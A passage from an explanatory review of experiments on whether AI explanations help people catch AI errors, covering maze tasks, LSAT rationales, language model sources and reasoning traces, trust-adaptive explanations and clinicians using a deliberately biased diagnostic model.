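The idea is still very plausible, and it fits older research on human groups. Psychologists found that a group does well on a problem when the member who has solved it can demonstrate the solution to the others. The others must know enough to recognise a right answer, even if they couldn't solve the problem themselves, so a correct derivation won't help a reader who can't follow algebra.

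Sometimes people can use an AI's explanation to confirm its answer but not to refute it. If the AI says a maze has a way out and draws an unbroken path through it, the answer is right. If the path crosses a wall, the maze may still have another way out. In the same way, someone who notices a bad reason for an answer has not yet shown that the answer is wrong. They may reject a right answer, and even if they avoid this mistake, they have to solve the problem from scratch.

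Many decisions cannot be verified when they have to be made. A loan officer cannot be certain from any list of factors that the van buyer will repay, because repayment depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. If Fok and Weld are right, explanations of credit scores can expose the occasional gross error but will rarely confirm that a score is correct.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

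Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is often a choice. In their account, people who could check an AI's answer weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from a right answer, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth it.

In a simple version of this reasoning, let p be the AI's accuracy, V the value of a right answer to the user, and c the cost of checking an answer and correcting it if necessary. A user who catches and corrects every error gains V in the share of cases where the AI is wrong, so checking pays only if

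(1 − p) × V > c

If the AI is right 80% of the time and each right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer earns one cent, checking is worth only a fifth of a cent. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by lowering c. The inequality also implies that users have less reason to check as the AI becomes more accurate. At 99% accuracy and 50 cents per answer, checking is worth only half a cent.

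Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and, in most of the experiments, was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a path to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

| What the researchers changed | How often people accepted wrong answers |
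|---|---|
| Added a highlighted path in small mazes (10 × 10 squares) | No clear change |
| Added a highlighted path in medium mazes (25 × 25) | No clear change |
| Added a highlighted path in large mazes (50 × 50) | Less often |
| Wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it, in medium and large mazes | More often than with highlights, and about as often as with no path |
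| Coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, in large mazes | Never |
| Raised the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, in large mazes | Less often |

An explanation can make an answer easy to verify without reducing overreliance, as the small mazes show. A highlighted path lets people check the exit in a maze of any size, but they can solve a small maze almost as quickly themselves. The written path contained the same information as the highlighted one but was much more tedious to follow, and it was no better than no explanation.

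In the last experiment, 76 people could solve a maze with only the AI's answer and earn 100 credits, or also see the path and earn fewer. They gave up about 17 more credits for the path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. So people valued explanations more when they saved more work.

The results support the general account, but researchers have had less success using it to predict when an explanation will help. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlighted paths would reduce overreliance in medium mazes. When the paths didn't, the researchers suggested that these mazes may not have been hard enough. They explain Bansal and colleagues' results similarly, supposing that the reviews were too easy and the LSAT explanations too complicated. Both suggestions may be right, but unless researchers measure in advance how much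 effort a task takes, they can explain almost any disappointing result by saying that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard.

The blue path produced the most striking result, an overreliance rate of 0%, but only 15 people saw it, and each had just three wrong answers to catch. The design also seems hard to apply to real systems, because a program that can detect where its path crosses a wall could reject that path and look for another.

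Mazes are an unusually favourable test of explanations because an unbroken path proves that the exit is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that SHAP values, by contrast, give users only a rough understanding of a model and don't necessarily show whether its answer is correct. The stakes were also low, and some participants enjoyed the mazes, which may have made them more willing to check.

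### Rationales for puzzles and for arguments

Language models can write a rationale for almost any answer, and whether the rationale helps seems to depend heavily on the task. After their puzzle experiment, in which people chose the missing panel of a visual pattern, Cohen and colleagues ran a similar one with ten LSAT questions. Each group had 20 students, and the AI was again right 60% of the time.

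| Task and what people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Errors recovered | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, probabilities for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles, rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| LSAT, nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
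| LSAT, rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The accuracy formula from the start of the report shows where the differences in accuracy came from. On the puzzles, people who saw rationales gained 5.0 percentage points over people who saw probabilities by following more of the AI's right answers (0.6 × 8.4), but lost 8.5 points by correcting fewer of its wrong ones (0.4 × 21.3). On the LSAT, people who saw rationales gained 16 points over people who saw only the AI's answer by following more right answers, and another 8 by correcting more wrong ones.

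Students given rationales answered 72.5% of the LSAT questions correctly, compared with 60% for the AI. Researchers had hoped explanations would produce this kind of result. However, nobody in this experiment answered the LSAT questions without the AI, so it is unclear whether the students would have done just as well alone.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that rationales suit LSAT questions because both are made of words. A reader can compare an argument about a passage with the passage itself, but has to translate a verbal description of a visual pattern back into shapes. This can't fully explain the result, because the expert explanations were also in words and helped much less. Cohen and colleagues had taken those explanations from Bansal and colleagues, who had found that they added no benefit beyond showing the AI's confidence.

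The recovery rates for the two tasks are also not directly comparable, because the puzzles had eight options and the LSAT questions had four. People who rejected every wrong AI answer and guessed among the remaining options would recover from 14% of errors on the puzzles and 33% on the LSAT. The 16.2% recovery rate with puzzle rationales is therefore little better than the 14% expected from guessing.

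Another of their experiments separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of the explanation. Twenty-seven students first solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw a rationale or a heatmap. They could change their answer at each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. So the explanations made the students more confident without making them more accurate. However, the students had already decided whether to accept the AI's answer before they saw the explanation, so it may have had less chance to change their minds.

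The comparison between rationales and probabilities provides only limited evidence. The differences in error recovery on the puzzles were not quite significant (p = .055), and the groups had different AIs. The rationales came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, and the probabilities from DCNet, a network trained on this kind of puzzle. To keep both AIs at 60% accuracy, the researchers gave the two groups different selections of puzzles. DCNet's mistakes may therefore have been easier to spot. In the LSAT experiment, the published test statistics for recovery and accuracy are identical, which is so unlikely that one of them is probably a copying error.

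Cohen and colleagues softened their conclusions when they revised the paper. The first version, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, stated that displays of uncertainty led to "significantly higher accuracy and error recovery" on the puzzles than explanations did. In the revised version, nothing added to the AI's answer produced a significant further gain on the puzzles, though the probabilities had the highest averages. The first version also called ratings such as trust and clarity poor predictors of performance. But in both comparisons, people were most accurate with the display that had the highest average trust rating.

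The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top two probabilities were more than 10 percentage points apart, and the student's answer had counted otherwise. This rule would have got 69.5% of the puzzles right, compared with 60.5% when the same students decided every case. It would have gained 11.5 points by keeping correct AI answers that students had overruled, and lost 2.5 points by keeping wrong ones that they had corrected. The calculation reuses the answers of 20 people, so it only suggests that such a rule is worth testing.

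### Wrong explanations for right answers

Most of these experiments test what happens when the AI's answer is wrong, but an explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be fooled*, found that people picked up faulty reasoning about the task from such explanations and did worse when they later worked without the AI.

An experiment that only measured how often people followed right answers would miss this harm. Suppose a credit score correctly predicts that an applicant will repay, but the explanation wrongly gives the applicant's postcode as the main reason. A loan officer who follows the score makes a good decision, but if the officer also learns to judge applicants by their postcodes, later decisions may be worse. An unfaithful explanation can therefore mislead someone who tries to learn from it, even if it does no harm to someone who can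 verify the answer and then forgets the explanation.

### Who feels responsible for the decision

Explanations might also lead people to check less by making the AI seem responsible for the result. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 200 people who judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. About half also saw SHAP values for the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the car data so that the AI was right only half the time.

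On average, participants replaced 1.0 right answers with the AI's wrong ones and corrected 0.6 of their mistakes by following it, so the advice did more harm than good. Participants who found the AI more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the result. Participants who held these two beliefs more strongly gave up more right answers. Once the researchers adjusted for both beliefs, participants who found the AI more transparent gave up fewer right answers. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency directly helps people resist bad advice but also makes them more likely to follow it, by raising their trust in the AI and shifting responsibility to it.

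The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion, because the researchers randomly assigned explanations but not trust or felt responsibility, which they measured in a survey after the twelve decisions. Someone who had just followed the AI many times might well say the AI was responsible for the outcome, in which case the behaviour would have caused the belief.

The direct link between explanations and behaviour was also weak. Seeing explanations had a correlation of 0.10 with felt responsibility and 0.11 with giving up right answers, both below the roughly 0.14 needed to reach the usual threshold for significance with 200 people. The idea is still sensible, and researchers could test it by telling some participants that they will have to defend their decisions and others that the AI's developers will.

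### Designs that make people think first

Designers can also change what people do before they see an explanation. Medicine has long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", known as cognitive forcing functions, to interrupt snap judgments. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such functions in an experiment with 199 people. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals, then choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each one by its flavour and carbohydrate content. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

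One forcing design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. Another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. Other groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, or had no AI. The share of people's answers that named the right ingredient was:

| Meals | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
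| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The designs also made people less willing to follow the AI in general. People must have named the right ingredient in roughly 67% of the meals the AI got right, by the accuracy formula, compared with 72% when they saw the suggestion immediately. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the errors people avoided roughly offset the good advice they rejected. A hospital might still prefer the forcing designs if following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

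Every group with an AI also saw explanations, so the experiment does not separate the explanations' effect on overreliance from that of the AI's suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more did worse on the meals it got wrong. People also found the forcing designs more complex, so a company that chose its design by customer ratings would probably drop the ones that helped customers catch errors.

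Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer does not reliably protect them from its errors. Matschak and colleagues recommend it as a safeguard, but their own participants answered first and still gave up one right answer each on average. Cau and Spano had earlier found no significant reduction in overreliance between types of explanation that people could request. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the approach to AI-assisted writing, cautions that too much friction can tire users and make their work worse.

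The benefits may also depend on the person. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, a trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers, which named both the right ingredient and the best replacement, from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers worry that such designs mainly help people who already like to think hard. But both groups improved by similar amounts at naming the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

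Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people judged loan or job applications. They compared explanations of the individual output, such as SHAP values, with more general rules or summaries of the model. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, less reflective people (those low in need for cognition) copied it in about 11% of cases with individual explanations and 28% with general ones. More reflective people copied it in 24% of cases with individual explanations and 17% with general ones. Cau and Spano recommend adapting explanations to the user's personality. That would be premature, because the reversal rests on only 133 decisions, is barely significant (p = .041), and could easily be due to chance.

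## Experiments with language models: rationales, sources and reasoning traces

LIME and SHAP produce an explanation only when someone runs them on a model's output, but a language model usually explains its answer unprompted. If a user asks whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, the model answers and then lists the years. It gives fluent explanations for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. A loan officer can easily tell a credit score from a bar chart of its causes, but a chatbot's answer and explanation are hard to separate because both are text in the same paragraph.

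Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that a language model's explanation gives reasons to think the answer is correct and may not describe how the model arrived at it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausibility (whether people find an explanation coherent), faithfulness, and utility (whether it helps people reach their goal). Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations, but the tests with planted hints showed that the faithfulness of these explanations is uneven. An unfaithful rationale can still help readers who check its claims, so experiments have to establish whether readers do check them.

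An early experiment suggests that people notice differences in how an AI justifies its answers only when they can compare responses. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help. The responses came in 11 styles. Some explained the suggested headline, some gave an explanation that the researchers had told the model to make up, and one only claimed that the AI had thought carefully about it. When people rated the responses one by one, their trust did not differ significantly between styles, and most agreed with "I trust this assistant" whichever style they saw. When they ranked responses side by side, which chatbots rarely let users do, they put explained headlines above the one with the empty claim, and ordinary explanations above made-up ones.

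### More agreement with right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. One participant said that the more explanation the chatbot gave, "the more I would be able to rely on it". The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, so they could control whether each answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. Every participant saw responses of each kind.

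Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Bansal and colleagues had found the same pattern with highlighted reviews and LSAT arguments. Kim and colleagues also found that explanations left people more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. The reduced interest in follow-up questions could matter a lot in ordinary use, where they are one of the few ways a user can discover a mistake.

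In a used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, GPT-5.1 judged whether each car's price was reasonable, and half of the participants also saw its short written explanations. Explanations significantly raised the share of right advice that people followed, from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = .007). People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant (p = .515). Because a nonsignificant difference does not rule out an effect, these results do not establish that explanations helped people accept good advice without also making them accept more bad advice.

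Mishra and colleagues warn against that reading. To show that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, they would have to increase the following of right advice reliably more than that of wrong advice, and they didn't (p = .387). People followed more of the right advice when they had explanations, but they also followed more of the wrong advice, 62.3% compared with 60.0% without explanations. The increase for wrong advice was smaller, and it was also harder to detect because only a quarter of the AI's verdicts, about four per person, were wrong. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, as expected when people simply agree more often with an AI that is usually right.

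They suggest that the explanations failed to help because they contained no new evidence about the car. A participant who read that the mileage was high for the price could already see both figures. The explanation described how the AI had weighed them, but the participant still could not check whether it had weighed them correctly.

### Longer answers and surer readers

The length of an explanation can persuade readers on its own. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's internal confidence, and calls the difference the calibration gap. If a model's internal probabilities give its answer a 60% chance of being right, but readers of its explanation put the chance at 85%, the calibration gap is 25 points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can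 tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model's confidence is usually higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones, while readers are about equally confident in both, the model's internal confidence contains information about its reliability that its text does not convey.

Longer explanations increased readers' confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Readers who treat detail as a sign of care are therefore relying on something that does not indicate correctness. Kim and colleagues note that people tend to favour long, detailed explanations and that developers tune models on people's preferences, which may make this problem worse and probably helps explain why chatbots are so wordy.

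The same researchers narrowed both gaps with a fairly simple change, adjusting the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. Unlike adding reasons, this gives readers information about the particular answer that they could not see before. However, its usefulness depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, the adjusted explanations will express the same confidence in both.

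### Contradictions and links

Kim and colleagues found two features that made people rely less on wrong answers. One was inconsistency, meaning statements in the explanation that could not all be true. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation was inconsistent than when it had a consistent explanation or none.

This is encouraging, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained an inconsistency, so readers had no such warning in the other nine cases. The researchers also used naturally occurring inconsistencies instead of planting them at random, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. If newer models contradict themselves less often but still make some mistakes, readers will get this warning less often.

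The other feature was a link to a source. Links made people rely more on right answers, though the effect was smaller than that of explanations. Links also made people rely less on wrong answers, whereas explanations made them rely more on those too.

It is less clear how links had this effect, because people opened one or more of them only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), who report that figure in *Show me the evidence*, suspect that the linked websites' credibility mattered more than their contents. That could explain why people accepted more right answers, but it doesn't explain well why they accepted fewer wrong ones, since a respectable name next to a wrong answer should make the answer more convincing. The minority of readers who checked the links could be enough to explain that drop. For example, if 70% of people would otherwise accept a wrong answer,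 and a quarter of them open the link and discover the truth, the rate falls to 52.5%.

The researchers had also vetted the linked pages for quality and accuracy, which ordinary users can't count on. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Liu and colleagues found that AI search engines frequently gave inaccurate sources and made statements that their sources did not support. Readers who don't open the links can't tell a vetted source from an irrelevant one.

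### Evidence on the same page

Far more people look at the evidence when it takes less effort. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to evaluate an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict (true or false), its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes they could open to see the documents the verdict relied on. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was wrong about half of the claims.

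One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest read a sentence that only restated the verdict and the percentage.

| | Verdict restated | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| People who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

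Only three of the 208 participants opened no documents, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons for the contrast with Kim and colleagues' experiment. The documents were on the same page, the explanations quoted from them, and checking facts may have seemed more serious than answering quiz questions.

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, right or wrong. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can easily reach the evidence. This is plausible, but with about 70 people per group the experiment could have missed a modest effect. People whose AI explained its verdict used slightly more of both its right and its wrong verdicts than people who saw only a restatement, which fits the familiar pattern.

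People who read an explanation were much less likely to open every document, apparently because it often gave them enough information or pointed them to the document that mattered. If they really used no more wrong verdicts as a result, the reading they saved would be a real benefit, though not the one researchers usually look for.

Participants also reported what they had based their decision on for each claim, and answered a trust questionnaire after all eight. People who trusted the AI more used its explanations more (r = .26), and people who trusted it less used the underlying evidence more (r = −.29). Both correlations are fairly weak, with trust accounting for only 7% of the variation in the use of explanations and 8% in the use of evidence.

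One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". For others, checking may have come first and led to a low trust score, because anyone who read the documents had a good chance of discovering that the AI was wrong about half the claims. Either way, these results are a problem for using a trust score as a trust indicator, because a high score may partly mean that people read the AI's account of the evidence instead of the evidence itself.

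Warren and colleagues report that trust correlated positively with following the AI's verdicts across all participants (r = .425) but negatively within each of the three groups. Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so these results can hardly both be correct, and one set of figures probably has its sign reversed.

Easy access to evidence doesn't guarantee that people judge it well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources and told participants to consider all the documents reasonably reliable, but some tried to guess the sources anyway. One was inclined to side with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources". Nothing on the page showed that a source was respectable, so the participant had apparently inferred it from the numbers.

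### Explanations that point to a clue

An explanation can also point readers to evidence in the question itself. Gor, Sung and colleagues studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), using a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players in nine teams. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then chose what to submit.

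One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the answer is element 7, nitrogen. One AI, RodeRunner, reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other, Magicarp, answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team had already answered nitrogen and kept that answer. The explanations were a much better guide here than the confidence scores, because the players could check the arithmetic.

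Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. In one round, a player said of one AI, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", and the team switched to that AI's correct answer.

Gor and colleagues then examined which features of an explanation predicted a correct answer and which predicted the players' choices. The best predictors of a correct answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy on its own) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72%), both as rated by a language model. The players' choices depended more on surface features. The presence of quotations predicted which explanation they chose with 70% accuracy, semantic similarity (a computed measure of closeness in meaning) with 66%, and overlap in wording with 63%. Only grounding in evidence was among the best predictors of both.

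Gor and colleagues therefore recommend that explanations cite the clues they rely on. That seems sensible as long as the citations help support the argument. If developers learn that quotations persuade people and add them to every explanation, readers will no longer be able to use quotations to tell good answers from bad ones.

These findings also come from observing a tournament, so they can't show that the citations caused the better decisions. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that the AIs with better explanations may have been answering easier questions. Explanations also played a small part in the teams' discussions. When teams revised an answer, they cited an AI's explanation in only 4.4% of cases and agreement between the AIs in 54.8%.

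Agreement from an AI could mislead teams. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to switch to the right one 64.5% of the time. Confidence scores did not help settle disagreements, and teams that followed them were right 52.3% of the time. The 16 AIs in the tournament came from different builders, and a 90% score from one did not mean the same as a 90% score from another.

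The teams nevertheless got 81.7% of these questions right after seeing the AIs' answers, up from 42.8% before. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have got 77.6%. People and AI together therefore did better than either alone, a rare result in earlier experiments. This was easier here than it would be elsewhere because the players were skilled and motivated, and the question writers had deliberately chosen questions on which people and AIs have different weaknesses.

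### The layout of a reasoning trace

When a model shows its reasoning step by step, developers can choose how to lay the steps out. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six layouts with 50 participants, using traces that GPT-5 had written:

- a direct answer without worked steps
- a plain chain of steps
- a chain chosen by majority vote among several, with a score for how many agreed
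- a plan followed by its execution
- a series of smaller problems that build up to the main one
- a general template filled in for the problem at hand

The problems were school arithmetic, factual questions that required combining several pieces of information, and logic puzzles. The researchers used only problems that GPT-5 had solved in all six layouts, so that the correctness of the answer would not affect the comparison. This left 27 of 140 candidates. They then planted one error, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, in each of 42 traces. Participants had to say whether a trace contained an error, find it and identify its type.

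People preferred the layouts with a plan or a series of smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors in the plain chain. The preferred layouts also led to more reports of errors in correct traces, and to a worrying combination of high trust and little willingness to check.

Lim and colleagues think that visible structure can hide errors or draw attention to the wrong place. A plan such as "add up the debts, then compare them with income" looks orderly even if the debts are added up incorrectly, and the reader must get through it before reaching the sum. In a plain chain, each step follows directly from the one before, so a reader can check the steps in order.

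This agrees with earlier signs that preference is a bad guide to usefulness. Buçinca and colleagues' participants, for example, found forcing designs more complex, but those designs helped them catch errors. The ranking of layouts may not hold for the traces that current models produce in everyday use, because the traces in this experiment averaged fewer than four steps. In a trace of several hundred steps, readers might need a plan to find their way around. The factual questions also had planted errors in only two layouts, the smaller problems and the template, so averaging over all subjects would compare these two on different material from the rest. Lim and colleagues therefore report the results for each subject separately.

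### Explanations only when trust is very low or very high

All of these experiments showed a given type of explanation to everyone assigned to see it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether offering explanations only at certain moments is better. Participants answered 30 questions. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned which answers were right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some participants were members of the public answering school science questions, and others were doctors choosing between diagnoses for fictional patients.

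Doctors' trust in the AI after one question was correlated with whether they accepted its diagnosis on the next. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore tried two remedies. When a person's trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, a reason its answer might be wrong. On questions where the person and the AI had initially disagreed, supporting explanations at low trust reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI. Counter-explanations at high trust reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%.

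Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well. Always showing supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. With one of the two AIs in the science task, it even made people with low trust reject more correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who constantly see explanations see many misleading ones and stop believing them.

Most of these experiments used a simulated AI whose accuracy the researchers could set, but they repeated the science task with a small, real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group. The figures again cover only questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed.

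| | No added explanations | Explanations depending on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are large improvements, and the way the model produced its counter-explanations may have contributed to them. The model answered each question ten times, with reasons, and gave the most common answer. Its counter-explanation was the reasoning from one of the attempts that had reached the other answer. If all ten attempts agreed, there was no counter-explanation. A counter-explanation was therefore a sign that the attempts had disagreed on that question. Ordinary rationales often lack this kind of information about the particular answer.

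Two features of the design make it uncertain how much the explanations themselves helped. First, people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, so some of the benefit may have come from the wait. In a separate test, a ten-second pause without any explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. Second, the low-trust comparisons involve whoever had low trust in each group, and explanations can change a person's trust on later questions. Over time, the low-trust people in the two groups may therefore no longer be comparable.

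To use this method, a company would also have to know how much each user trusts its AI. The researchers could ask users after every question. When they tried to estimate trust from the record of right and wrong answers instead, their best estimates correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.51), and no way of estimating trust was good at detecting moments when it was low or high.

Srinivasan and Thomason recognise that the fixed thresholds have a deeper weakness, because high trust is a mistake only if the AI doesn't deserve it. Their simulated AIs were right 64% or 71% of the time, and the doctors on their own were right 74%, so a doctor who gave the AI a 9 for trust was overrating it. If the AI were right 99% of the time, a 9 would be reasonable, and a counter-explanation would usually encourage the doctor to reject a right answer.

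### Questions with no single right answer

People also ask language models whether to take a promotion or how to respond to a friend. Nobody can count how often such advice is right, so measures of error recovery and appropriate reliance don't apply. The only question left is whether the person has good reasons for following the advice, and the explanation might then matter more than the answer.

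Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested how much people care about an adviser's reasons. Their 121 participants first completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a presentation for work. Three AI advisers replied to each. For a participant who valued kindness more than achievement, the replies to this dilemma would be:

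| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | How often participants chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares reasons only | Stay at home | A lasting friendship means not overextending yourself | 40% |
| Shares both | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Shares decision only | Go to the party | Keeping your word strengthens your reputation | 29% |

When choosing which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision, participants most often picked the one that used the participants' own values to argue for the opposite decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice that offers an alternative based on what they care about.

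A simpler explanation is that participants chose advisers based on their recommendations and ignored their reasons. Two of the three advisers always recommended the same option, so anyone who preferred the other option had only one adviser to choose. The researchers inferred which decision participants favoured from the values questionnaire and did not ask them what they would do. If participants ignored the reasons, preferred the other option in 40% of cases, and otherwise split evenly between the two advisers who agreed, the result would be 40%, 30% and 30%, almost exactly what Park and colleagues found. The fairest test of whether reasons matter compares the two advisers who recommended the same option for different reasons. Participants chose them about equally often (p = .54).

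The later part of the experiment is more convincing. Participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as replying to an apology, screening job candidates or dividing a donation among charities, and this time they could also choose no adviser. They chose none in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. The tasks were identical, so the difference shows how much more reluctant people were to hand over a decision than to ask for advice. They chose none in 27% of cases when the adviser would draft a message for them to review, though those messages concerned different situations. When the adviser would act for them, even one that shared both their values and their decisions had no clear advantage over the others.

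## Evidence from professional work: experiments, interviews and observation

Most participants in the experiments described so far were crowd workers or students who judged mazes, tweets or used cars for a small payment. Professionals might do better. A doctor knows where pneumonia appears on an X-ray and could notice when a heatmap highlights somewhere else. Doctors are also responsible for their patients, so they have more reason to check. But they are often in a hurry, and explanations have to fit into their existing routines and tools.

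### Heatmaps from a biased model

An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, tested whether clinicians would notice when an AI was faulty. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. In an online survey, they read about nine patients with acute respiratory failure, saw each patient's laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They had no AI advice for the first two cases. In the next six, an AI rated the likelihood of each diagnosis, and about half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the X-ray regions behind its rating. For the last case, they saw a colleague's opinion instead.

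In three of the six AI cases, the ratings came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of these models rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

Without AI, clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. Their accuracy then changed as follows:

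| | AI rating only | AI rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not offset the harm of the biased model. Clinicians who saw them did about 2.3 points better than those who saw only the biased ratings, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even the top of that range is less than two-thirds of the 11.3 points clinicians lost with the biased model. The Hospitalist reports that the loss was mainly in specificity, which means clinicians were diagnosing conditions the patients did not have.

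Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the explanations obvious and was surprised that clinicians did not act on them. Ferrario and Loi's dermatologist was supposed to override the AI on the same kind of clue. Ribeiro and colleagues' graduate students reacted to the snow behind the wolves, but they had been asked whether to trust the classifier. The clinicians in Jabbour's study were trying to diagnose a patient, and had to work out for themselves that a coloured patch over the spine meant something was wrong with the model.

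The experiment was a web survey, and each clinician saw only three biased ratings. Someone who used such a model for months might notice that it found pneumonia in nearly every elderly patient, though a trial published in November 2026 gives some reason to doubt it. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes the trial, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. The trial did not study explanations, so it doesn't show whether an explanation would have alerted the physicians.

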